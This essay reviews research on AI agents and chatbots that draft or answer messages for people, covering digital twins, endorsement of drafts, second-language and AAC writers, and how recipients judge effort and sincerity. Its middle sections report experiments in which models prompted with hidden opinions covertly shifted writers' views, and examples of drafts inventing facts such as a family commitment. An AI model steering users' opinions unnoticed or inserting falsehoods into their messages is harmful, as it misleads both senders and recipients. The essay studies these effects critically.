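Park and colleagues found that most of the distortions Peng and colleagues had described depended on how much information the twin had about the person. They compared each twin with a generic one that had no information about anybody. Twins given only demographics agreed with the generic twin 75% of the time and with the actual person 61%. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic twin 64% of the time and with the person 73%. An agent with little information about the worker may therefore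 give Priya the answer it would give on behalf of almost anyone.

Both studies found that twins acted too rationally, and interviews and surveys did nothing to reduce this.

### Which records help

Few people will give a two-hour interview so that an agent can answer their email. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether existing records could replace the interview. They built digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that asks each person hundreds of questions, and had three open-weight models predict the answers to 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit for near misses. The best correlation was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues found.

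The held-out questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, which probably made them easier, because a person's answers about employment and family often indicate how they will answer other questions on those topics. The comparison suggests that a twin does best on questions similar to ones the person has already answered.

The form of the record also mattered. In every model, the original questions and answers worked better than a narrative summary of the person. The bullet points that Park and colleagues made from interviews were almost as useful as the interviews themselves, perhaps because they kept the individual answers, but the self-written paragraphs were no more useful than demographics. If the same holds for email, a record such as "refused a Sunday shift in March, accepted one in May when Priya was ill" would be more useful to an agent than a description of the worker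 as helpful and hard-working.

More records don't always improve a model's predictions, because the model may not identify which ones matter. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) describes a system for predicting whether people would buy a product, such as a box of fruit juice, at a given price. The system first proposed six characteristics that might affect the decision and found each person's survey answers about them. It then tested whether adding the answers about each characteristic improved its predictions for 20 people and 20 products. It kept only the two that helped, restraint in spending and a preference for unusual brands, and wrote a rule for when each should count.

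The researchers then tested this rule on 30 other people and 20 other products. They scored the predictions against the purchase answers these people had given in two survey waves. Replacing the full survey history with the relevant answers, which came from only seven questions, raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave and from 55.8% to 62.6% in the other. Larger models given the full history did not do significantly better than the small model given the relevant answers.

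Still, random guessing would be right 50% of the time on these questions, and people repeated their own answers 85% of the time. Selecting the evidence raised the twin's accuracy to only about a third of the way from 50% to 85%. The system also needed 400 known decisions of the same kind to learn from. An agent might collect that many for shift swaps across a whole workplace, but not for questions that come up once a year.

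### The right answer with the wrong reasons

Suppose the agent correctly predicts that the worker would turn down Sunday, and tells Priya that the worker is busy that day. The worker would have refused because they were exhausted. Priya might now offer Saturday or ask about the following Sunday, but if she had known the real reason, she would have let her colleague rest for a week. A digital twin test would count this prediction as a success because it would score only the "no".

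Reasons matter even more in a message that argues for something. The worker mildly supports the rule against last-minute swaps, and a twin might predict that from their other opinions about work. If the twin also drafted an explanation, it might write that the rule would make staffing more predictable, a common reason for such rules. But the worker might support the rule only because they find it hard to say no to Priya. The manager would then know the worker's position but respond to an argument the worker doesn't care about.

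Showing which evidence a twin used doesn't solve this problem. Deng and colleagues can identify which survey answers affected each prediction, but they caution that this explains the simulation's behaviour, not the person's psychology. A taste for unusual brands may help predict that someone won't buy a popular fruit juice, even if they simply dislike the flavour.

Models and people seem to reach some decisions quite differently. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave twins problems on which people make well-known errors. One scenario is designed to show that people judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in this scenario, but across five models, only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused it. In another problem, a number shown beforehand usually sways people's estimates of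 how many African countries there are. Three of the models gave the correct figure of 54 for more than 90% of their twins. People may decide as they do partly because of their hesitations and mistakes, and a twin that lacks these may have to give some other reason.

Zhang and Ma also compared twins with people on free writing in English and Chinese. Twins with more personal data came closer to the psychological themes in people's writing, but still differed from people in their language and in details particular to each person. Free writing is closer to a test of reasons than multiple-choice questions are, but a twin could write about the right themes and still get someone's reason for a particular decision wrong.

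The accuracy figures for the interview, survey and purchase twins don't measure people's reasons. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the researchers in the 2024 interview study compared recorded answers and did not ask people close to the participants whether they could tell a twin from the real person. Asking them wouldn't have tested reasons either, since acquaintances can find a wrong answer plausible, as with Guo and colleagues' question about cities.

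A more direct test would use a sender's real correspondence. Researchers could hide the sender's replies, have a twin answer the original messages, and score its decisions and reasons separately. Senders would need to record their own reasons before reading the twin's, since a persuasive draft might change their account. Researchers would also need to compare the twin with a generic model, because either could give "I'm tired" as a plausible reason for refusing almost any shift.

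### When an agent can answer without asking

Prediction is safest when the person has already stated a view on the matter. If the worker has told the agent never to accept Sundays, it can refuse Priya with little guesswork, and it can give the real reason if the worker has recorded one. If the agent has only the worker's personality and past messages about other subjects, it is in much the same position as the twins that Peng and colleagues tested.

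The person's view also has to be stable. A worker's preference for morning shifts may last for years, but their willingness to do an extra shift may disappear after a bad night's sleep. Answers to familiar questions are easier to predict, since the worker's replies to many earlier swap requests are better evidence than their general attitude to work.

How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, L the cost of a wrong reply and c the cost of interrupting the worker to ask. Sending without asking is worthwhile when

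(1 − p) × L < c, or p > 1 − c/L.

Suppose an interruption takes one minute of the worker's time. If the manager asks whether the worker would prefer pizza or curry at the staff lunch, a wrong answer might be about as bad as losing two minutes, so the agent needs to be right only half the time to justify answering without asking. If the agent wrongly accepts Sunday, and Priya holds the worker to a message they never read, the worker could lose eight hours. The agent would then need to be right more than 1 − 1/480, or about 99.8%, of the time.

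The best prompted twins in the interview study matched people's answers 73% of the time. Even if an agent did as well with email, which these survey results can't establish, it could choose someone's lunch but shouldn't accept a work shift for them. The average also doesn't show which individual predictions are reliable. An agent would need to recognise whether it has a recorded answer or is guessing, and ask the person about any guess that could do harm if wrong.

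For Priya's swap, the agent could ask the worker, "Sunday for Tuesday?" A one-word reply would settle the decision but wouldn't include a reason, so the agent should either leave the reason out or ask for it too.

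## Whether approving a draft makes it the sender's message

The worker reads the warm refusal to Priya, thinks "that'll do" and presses send. This approval seems to matter, and an agent that replies without asking would skip it. A sender endorses a draft when they accept it as saying what they mean. If the worker has endorsed the draft, the words may seem to be theirs, whoever or whatever produced them.

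### Borrowed words

People put their names to other people's sentences long before chatbots existed. A history of ghostwriting in the magazine Maisonneuve (2006) quotes an 1889 newspaper about an American millionaire who advertised for a private secretary to issue all his invitations and write all his speeches. The guests presumably understood the invitations to be from the millionaire.

A spokesperson may even choose the words on the spot. If a minister's spokesperson announces that the minister will resign, the minister has announced it and can't object later that they never said the words themselves. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* extends the idea to software, such as a program that writes a doctor's morning update on an infant in intensive care. It argues that such software can speak well enough to act as a proxy for a person or a company.

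The worker has a stronger claim to the message than the minister, because the worker saw the exact words before they went out. Grice's account of meaning also allows someone who signs a printed birthday card to mean the verse inside it, as long as they intend the recipient to take it as their greeting. In the same way, the worker can mean "I won't be able to take your shift" without having written it.

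Some philosophers doubt that a machine's output can count as anyone's word. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action only a morally responsible agent can perform. Nobody can hold a machine responsible, so they conclude that there are limits on when its output can give people a reason to believe something. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that calling a chatbot someone's proxy doesn't solve the problem. These arguments are most troubling when no person has checked the text, because once the worker approves the draft, Priya can hold the worker responsible for what it says.

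### Being answerable and having meant it

Approving a message makes the sender responsible for it, but doesn't determine what they meant. A tenant who signs an agreement without reading it may owe a cleaning fee they didn't know about. If the worker skims the draft, misses the invented family commitment, and sends it, Priya can fairly complain when she finds out. The worker is responsible for the falsehood even though they never intended her to believe it.

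The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* stresses how much a person commits to by asserting something, including what their terms mean. A sender can make these commitments for a sentence a model wrote, but only by thinking about the sentence. Approving a whole message in one tap doesn't show that the sender has thought about each sentence in it.

The comparison with ghostwriters also depends on the ghostwriter knowing the speaker. Joel Deane, who wrote for Australian Labor leaders, describes the speechwriter's job as hunting down the speaker's beliefs and ideas, then making the speaker "sound like an amplified version" of themselves (quoted in Richardson 2017). A chatbot given an eight-word prompt hasn't searched for the sender's beliefs, though it may well produce a message that sounds like an amplified version of the sender.

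Human ghostwriters also get their clients' meaning wrong. Maisonneuve's history includes a question that Malcolm X asked Alex Haley, who was ghostwriting his autobiography, "Whose book is this?" A sender can challenge a draft like this only if they read it, have an intention definite enough to compare it with, notice the difference in wording, and think a correction is worth the trouble. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, the sender will correct only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the mistakes. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows how a fairly careful sender could still leave most mistakes uncorrected.

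### How much people change

Röttger and colleagues told writers to edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and usually not by much. The median edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical text.

Each writer had already written a paragraph of their own, so convenience can't explain why they liked the AI drafts. They strictly preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet readers found the same writers more extreme, and 7.8 points out of 100 more confident, in the AI-assisted paragraphs than in the ones they wrote themselves. Many writers apparently endorsed text that changed how their opinions came across.

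The earlier writers may not have known that this could happen, so Röttger and colleagues showed some of 669 new writers a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. None of the warnings significantly changed how often they edited or which version they preferred, even though writers in the main study had rated this effect only 35 out of 100 for acceptability on average. But writers can't learn from a general warning which sentence to change, and each sentence may look fine on its own.

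These writers were study participants, and nobody they knew would receive their paragraphs. Clinicians who answer patients have more at stake and edit far more. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft for 58% of the 919 messages they sent, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those. So about a quarter of all the messages contained more than a tenth of a draft.

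In one case, the draft said that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms and told the patient to send a sample after that. In the reply, the clinician sympathised with the patient, named the planned test and advised waiting four weeks. This clinician knew what they meant to say and knew enough to see where the draft fell short of it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives an example in which a physician replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that, in real use, few clinicians adopted them and nearly all drafts needed editing.

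Clinicians check some parts of a message more closely than others. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which examples showed physicians changing the substance of drafts but keeping the pleasantries, although some physicians found the tone too nice. Having a draft also increased their reading time without reducing their reply time. If the worker edits the same way, they will delete the family commitment and leave "Always happy to help another time".

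Experts notice when a draft sounds too certain. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often qualified definite statements about diagnoses and causes. Omissions are harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes made by speech recognition. But it warns that spotting an omission requires recognising that something is absent. A draft to Priya could leave out Tom altogether and still read well.

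People also read closely when a message is personal. Baumler and colleagues' study of wedding vows and apologies required participants to spend at least two minutes on each draft, and participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said that when style mattered to them in future, they would edit a draft, while 20 said they would write alone and three said they would use the draft unchanged.

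Senders may check a draft less carefully when it is in their own style. In the experiment reported in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI suggestions made up about 28% to 30% of the final text, and writers revised less than they did without AI. When the suggestions matched their style, writers used about five percentage points more of them and felt more ownership of the result. The paper treats this as a benefit, and for many senders it is. But "might manage sat tho" sounds exactly like the worker, who could be less likely to notice that it offers a shift they don't want.

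A person's name on a text is not strong evidence that they feel it is their own. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites research in which people felt less ownership as the AI's share of the text grew, but still called themselves the authors. They were also more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI. Satisfaction is not strong evidence either, since heavy chatbot users can be satisfied with essays that they say no longer have the writer's voice.

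### When the draft changes the intention

A sender approves a draft by comparing it with what they mean. If reading the draft has already changed what they mean to match it, they will find nothing to correct.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues were the first to show such a change of opinion on a public issue, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which continued their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions told the model to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. Writers could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

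Writers with the supportive model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had a similar effect in the other direction. Each model moved the opinions in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the supportive model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Survey answers shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, enough to move an average person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile.

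The posts therefore shifted further toward the model's opinion than their writers' own views did, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Some writers came to share the model's opinion, but others probably expressed some of it in their posts without ever coming to share it.

Laziness explains only part of this. Writers composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any text from the model and took only 11.5% entirely from it. Even when writers spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences, their posts leaned towards the side its suggestions favoured, by 0.34 standard deviations. Among people whose own view the suggestions opposed, only 30% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, and only about 20% thought the model had influenced their argument.

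The model's suggestions favored one opinion more persistently than an ordinary writing assistant's would. GPT-3's suggestions tended to shift toward the writer's view when the writer argued strongly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a restatement of the assigned opinion just before the writer's latest sentence. They also measured writers' opinions only once, soon after the writing.

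Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed some of these limits. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Suggestions in favour of testing moved writers' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect.

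Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words. These people selected themselves, so they may differ from the control group. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, this group probably started out less favourable to testing than average, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

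In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw biased suggestions moved towards the view those suggestions favoured, and the control group didn't. Warning people beforehand or telling them about the bias afterwards made no difference: "nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Neither experiment showed whether the change lasts.

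For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated model, while playing back a recording of each person's session. Many had begun with an idea of their own, but when they paused to phrase it, they read the model's suggestion and considered whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Several then added examples from their own lives to support the model's points. The participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything.

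The worker could easily do the same with the rule against late swaps, which they support because they find it hard to say no to Priya. If the model suggests the point about predictable staffing, the worker might accept it because it is true and add a story about a chaotic Tuesday. The story is real and the worker stands by every word, but they may have half forgotten their original reason.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of mentioning that topic in their posts. In the parts they typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this association must reflect what people had already chosen to write about, because the model continued their own text, and someone who had started on bullying would get suggestions about bullying. But people were randomly assigned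 a model, and those given the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did. Writers took about 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner, perhaps because judging its suggestions took time.

Talking to a chatbot may influence people less than writing with one. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who discussed an issue with a chatbot changed their opinions by 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than people who read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot moved much further, by 1.2 points, towards the other side. The human result is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.174 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.46, so an effect nearly as large as the one for standardised testing remains possible.

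Writers don't always adopt what a model suggests. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes mixed results on whether gender bias passes from a model to its users. In one earlier study it cites, people's stories leaned towards gender stereotypes even when the model suggested words that went against them.

### Writing alone changes minds too

Defenders of drafting can reply that people rarely begin with a finished intention and often find out what they think by writing, as did the student who became more hostile to self-driving cars while revising an essay. Psychologists find that people are more easily persuaded by arguments they come up with themselves. We wouldn't usually call a message unfaithful because its sender worked out the point while drafting it.

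This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only the sender's first thought is real. If the worker considers the point about staffing and decides it matters more than their trouble with Priya, a message that makes the point conveys what they now mean, just as it would if a colleague had persuaded them.

But the control groups in these experiments were writing too, so the measured shifts are what the suggestions added to any effect of writing itself. Someone who writes alone also mostly searches their own memory for ideas, whereas someone who writes with a model chooses among the ideas it offers and usually can't tell if those lean one way. The worker could record their original reason by typing "for the rule, because I can't say no to Priya" before opening the chatbot, so that if they changed their mind they could see that they had.

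### Writing in a second language

Suppose the worker's first language is Polish. Without help, they might write "I cannot. You must find other person", which sounds much harsher than they feel. "I'm afraid I can't, so it's best to ask someone else" is closer to what they mean, and they may recognise it as right even though they couldn't have written it.

Choosing between close alternatives is harder. "I'm afraid I can't", "I'd rather not" and "I'm not sure I can" all look like polite refusals, but Priya could reasonably try to persuade her colleague after the second and wait for an answer after the third. *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (2023) reports interviews with 15 people who write English as a second language. They struggled to judge and compare AI suggestions, especially those without explanations.

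*Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools* (2024) tested a tool with features to help such writers assess each paraphrase. The less proficient writers relied on these features most and often trusted the AI's fluency over their own judgment. So the people a draft would help most are often the least able to check it. Translating the draft back into Polish would expose an invented family commitment, but might not preserve the difference between "I can't" and "I'm not sure I can".

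Fluent wording also removes a clue that the writer is still learning English. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, AI assistance multiplied the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker by 4.1. This may spare second-language writers some prejudice. But if Priya can tell that her colleague is still learning English, she'll probably forgive "You must find other person". A fluent sentence that is slightly too cold or hesitant gives her no such reason to forgive it.

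For this worker, the draft has to be better than the harsh message they would have sent alone. A draft that gets the friendliness right and the firmness slightly wrong may be an improvement for them, but it would be worse than no draft for a colleague who can write "Can't do Friday, sorry" and know exactly how it sounds.

### When every correction is slow

Many people who can't rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes devices that speak typed text aloud. They may know exactly what they mean and notice at once that a draft is wrong, but changing it is hard.

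Weinberg et al. (2025), in *I, Robot?*, put the usual speed of AAC users at 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for speech. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) gives a lower figure for users who don't speak, often under ten words a minute and nearer five on average. At those speeds, the worker's blunt message about Friday and its polished version would take the following times:

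| Speed | Blunt message (19 words) | Polished message (45 words) | Replacing a phrase with six new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words a minute | 3 min 48 s | 9 min | 1 min 12 s |
| 15 words a minute | 1 min 16 s | 3 min | 24 s |
| Speech, 150 words a minute | 8 s | 18 s | 2 s |

These times leave out finding and selecting the old phrase, which can also be slow. A sender who types five words a minute may notice that "when you get a chance" is too relaxed but leave it in. They have then approved the phrase because replacing it wasn't worth a minute's work, even though it isn't what they mean.

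In conversation, a sender who takes too long to correct a draft can also miss their turn. *Why So Serious?* (2024), which studied AAC users making jokes, cites earlier research in which AAC users seemed more competent when their timing matched their partner's. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports that when time was short, AAC users accepted less control over their words to make a funny comment sooner. A perfectly worded joke that arrives after the subject has changed doesn't do what the sender wanted, so a nearly right one delivered on time may be more faithful to their intent.

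The same paper notes that AAC users worry about AI making everyone sound alike and blurring the line between their own voice and the system's. In response to such concerns, Weinberg et al. explored whether a model fine-tuned on an AAC user's own communication could make communicating faster while preserving the person's identity. A draft that starts closer to the sender's wording should also need fewer of those laborious corrections.

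*It's Complicated* (2026) points out that people differ in how much accuracy they would trade for speed. The paper suggests recording when AAC users accept a prediction as close enough and when they feel compelled to edit it. Users could also review their own logs later and rate how accurately each message expressed what they wanted to say. This would help separate the sentences they meant from those they accepted only because fixing them would have taken too long.

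A slow typist doesn't always need a draft. At five words a minute, "Can't do Friday. Done six. Ask Tom today. Sorry." takes under two minutes to type, and Priya learns nearly everything from it. But a hundred-word reply to the manager about the swap rule would take 20 minutes, so without help the sender might just write "I support it". The manager could learn more about what the sender thinks from a draft that explains their reasons, even if one of them is slightly wrong. Someone who types 40 words a minute could write the whole reply in two and a half minutes, so they have much less excuse for leaving the wrong reason in.

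## What recipients infer about the sender's effort and sincerity

Suppose a worker promised to cover Priya's Saturday shift and forgot, so Priya had to leave her sister's birthday party and go in. If the worker sends a long, considerate apology, Priya will learn something from the words and from the effort that seems to have gone into them, since someone who didn't care probably wouldn't have bothered. But if a chatbot wrote the message in five seconds, she will overestimate the effort, even if every word is true.

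### Why effort counts as evidence

Economists call evidence of this kind a signal, following Michael Spence's work on job markets in the 1970s. The argument depends on how much effort a message takes from different senders. Suppose any colleague in this position would work for up to 20 minutes to be forgiven. One who feels bad has been thinking about Saturday ever since, and could write a good apology in 10 minutes. One who doesn't care would need 30 minutes to work out what to say, so they don't write it. Priya can therefore conclude that anyone who sends her a good apology feels bad.

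With a chatbot, the sincere and insincere colleagues can both produce the apology in a minute, so both send it and Priya can't tell them apart. For the apology to show sincerity, it had to take more effort from the insincere colleague than from the sincere one, even if the sincere one found it easy to write.

Real people are less predictable, so the evidence is a matter of degree. Suppose half of all colleagues in this position care. Without a chatbot, 80% of those who care and 20% of those who don't would write a thoughtful apology. The chance that the writer of one cares is then

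(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If chatbots raise those shares to 95% and 85%, the chance falls to about 53%, barely above the 50% Priya started with, even if the wording is identical. (These numbers are invented.)

The argument applies mainly to messages that express attitudes such as regret and gratitude. A recipient doesn't need proof of effort to believe a message that just says "I can't do Friday".

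### When job applications became cheap

Researchers can test this with job applications, because they can observe both what applicants write and whom employers hire. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score a large share of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each addressed the particular job.

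| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Did a higher score predict a job completed with five stars? | Yes | No |
| Did more time on the application predict it? | Yes | Yes |

Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job post and writing a proposal. Even that small effort was informative, because those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and did better work if hired. Employers didn't measurably value correct grammar or a professional tone by themselves.

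In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average in the later period, and the ones workers spent longer on scored lower. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer judge effort from the text. Scores became more spread out, but they no longer predicted who would do the job well.

The average job also attracted more applications after ChatGPT, up from 29 to 63, so employers may simply have read each one less carefully. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals, and estimate that employers there would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Real employers, however, still gave proposals some weight.

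*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million applications on the same site. After the launch, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't see who had used it. Applicants who still wrote their own letters therefore got less credit for the effort.

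Employers relied more on evidence that was harder to fake. The correlation between being contacted and an applicant's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22%. Priya could likewise judge the apology by whether her colleague usually turns up, but a new colleague has no such record.

Editing may preserve some of the value of a drafted application. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing an AI draft, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the whole difference.

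### Recipients who don't think of AI

Recipients of personal messages do not seem to have adjusted in this way. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex: a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT had written all four, but the researchers told different readers different things about who wrote them. Readers then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence.

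| What readers knew about the email | Average impression of Alex (standardised) |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot may have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who knew nothing judged Alex as favourably as those who believed that Alex had written every word. Raising the possibility of AI made them only a little more critical. If an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain ones, the weight on AI is

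(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2,

so these readers reacted as if there were a one-in-five chance that a chatbot had written the email.

About 46% of participants had used a chatbot for a message in the previous two weeks. This doesn't prove that one in five is too low, since someone who used a chatbot once may have written dozens of other messages alone. But readers who didn't know how a message was written reacted as if the chance of chatbot use were zero, which is certainly too low.

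*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment with 654 people, whose scenarios included an apology for a cancelled dinner. Readers who knew nothing about the source assumed as much mental effort as readers who thought a person had written the text. Readers who knew about the AI penalized the sender entirely because they believed the sender had made less effort and the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than anyone else.

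Readers in both experiments were imagining the messages, and the emails with disclosed AI use were written entirely by AI. The results may not apply to a worker who rewrites half of a draft, or to Priya, who knows how her colleague usually writes.

Recipients also mind other kinds of help. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei studied replies from a fictional friend called Taylor. According to The Decoder, 208 participants told Taylor about burnout, a conflict with a colleague or an upcoming birthday, and then learned what help Taylor had used to reply. Those who learned that AI had helped thought Taylor had made less effort. They also felt less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it.

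Help from another person had much the same effect as help from AI. Liu's 2023 study at Ohio State University, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, found no significant difference between the two in perceived effort, satisfaction or uncertainty. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that people object more to a friend handing off the job than to the use of a machine.

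### Suspicion that falls on the wrong people

Some recipients suspect senders of using AI, but they may suspect the wrong ones. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. The app gave randomly chosen participants suggested replies to tap, and their partners couldn't see whether they had them. Afterwards, participants rated their partner and guessed how often the partner had used suggestions.

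People's guesses about whether their partner was using suggestions correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). The more they suspected it, the less cooperative and friendly they found their partner, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. Yet actual use made partners seem more cooperative and friendly. Because access to suggestions was random and hidden, the researchers could attribute this improvement to the replies themselves, which tended to be positive.

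The harm from suspicion is less certain because suspicion was not randomly assigned. A partner who already seemed cold might also have seemed more likely to use ready-made replies. The suggested replies were also short, so people might react differently to a long apology from a chatbot.

In *Why I am not reading your AI-generated email*, Blekhman (2026), a professor who recruits students and researchers to a laboratory, reports now getting about 20 emails a day from people who want to join. Blekhman believes almost all are AI-generated, and they have the same structure, length and tone. Blekhman can't tell whether the applicants have read the laboratory's papers, as they claim, or even whether they know their software has emailed the laboratory. Its website now warns that clearly AI-generated emails are unlikely to get a reply.

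This is one person's account, and Blekhman can't check which applicants used AI. But it suggests why some recipients become suspicious when most don't. Someone who gets twenty similar emails a day can notice a pattern that Priya would never see in a single apology. Molnar told Dolan that the next experiments will test whether high stakes or bad experiences make people more suspicious.

Blekhman doesn't mind if applicants use AI to polish what they have written. But it would be hard to tell from the email alone whether an applicant spent an evening on a draft and had a chatbot tidy it, or just gave the chatbot a one-line prompt. A nervous applicant who wrote a stiff, formal email without help might also go unanswered.

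### Accurate words that the recipient doesn't believe

An apology can fail because its words misstate what the worker feels, or because Priya doesn't believe words that are accurate.

| | Priya believes the apology | Priya doubts the apology |
|---|---|---|
| The worker feels the regret it expresses | She understands her colleague | She thinks a sincere colleague is insincere |
| The chatbot added regret the worker doesn't feel | She is misled | She is right to doubt it |

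Editing the draft can make misstatements less likely, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a model will misread the message if Priya uses one to summarise her messages. Editing also does much less to stop Priya from disbelieving the message, because the worker could spend half an hour making every sentence true and she would still see only fluent text that anyone could have produced in a minute.

Skepticism also doesn't protect recipients very well against false messages, because most readers in these experiments weren't suspicious. They would probably have believed an expression of regret that a chatbot had invented, and they would have had no more reason to suspect that a polite message hid anger. Chen and Chen found that polishing a message can make such anger very hard to detect.

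A recipient can accept what a message says and still think less of the person who sent it, so researchers need to ask about both. In an early study, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, Diamond (2024) asked only about the message. The 26 participants, mostly university students, rated 18 short texts. Labels about AI help made no significant difference to their ratings of tone, clarity or how well the writer had conveyed their intent.

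### Whether the sender should disclose AI use

The case against disclosing AI help is that it can make a sincere apology less convincing. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people read a message from a man called John about a neighbourhood event and rate his warmth from 1 to 7. Half saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message.

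| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he apologised or gave thanks, but not when he boasted or blamed the reader. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat a labelled message as weaker evidence of character, whether good or bad. But the small increases in perceived warmth for boasts and blame could be due to chance, so the evidence that disclosure weakens an apology is stronger than the evidence that it softens an accusation.

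Readers were fairly charitable about why John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons they gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the right words, 11 that he was lazy, and only 9 that he didn't care about the reader. They rated him less competent, but few thought he had no feelings to express.

What the sender discloses may also matter. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which readers were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to write an apology, but minded less if the AI had only translated the text or corrected the grammar. If the worker writes in Polish and has a chatbot translate, a note saying so should therefore do less damage than a general AI label. But the note might not remove the penalty, because Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found one for AI-assisted messages as well as for wholly AI-written ones.

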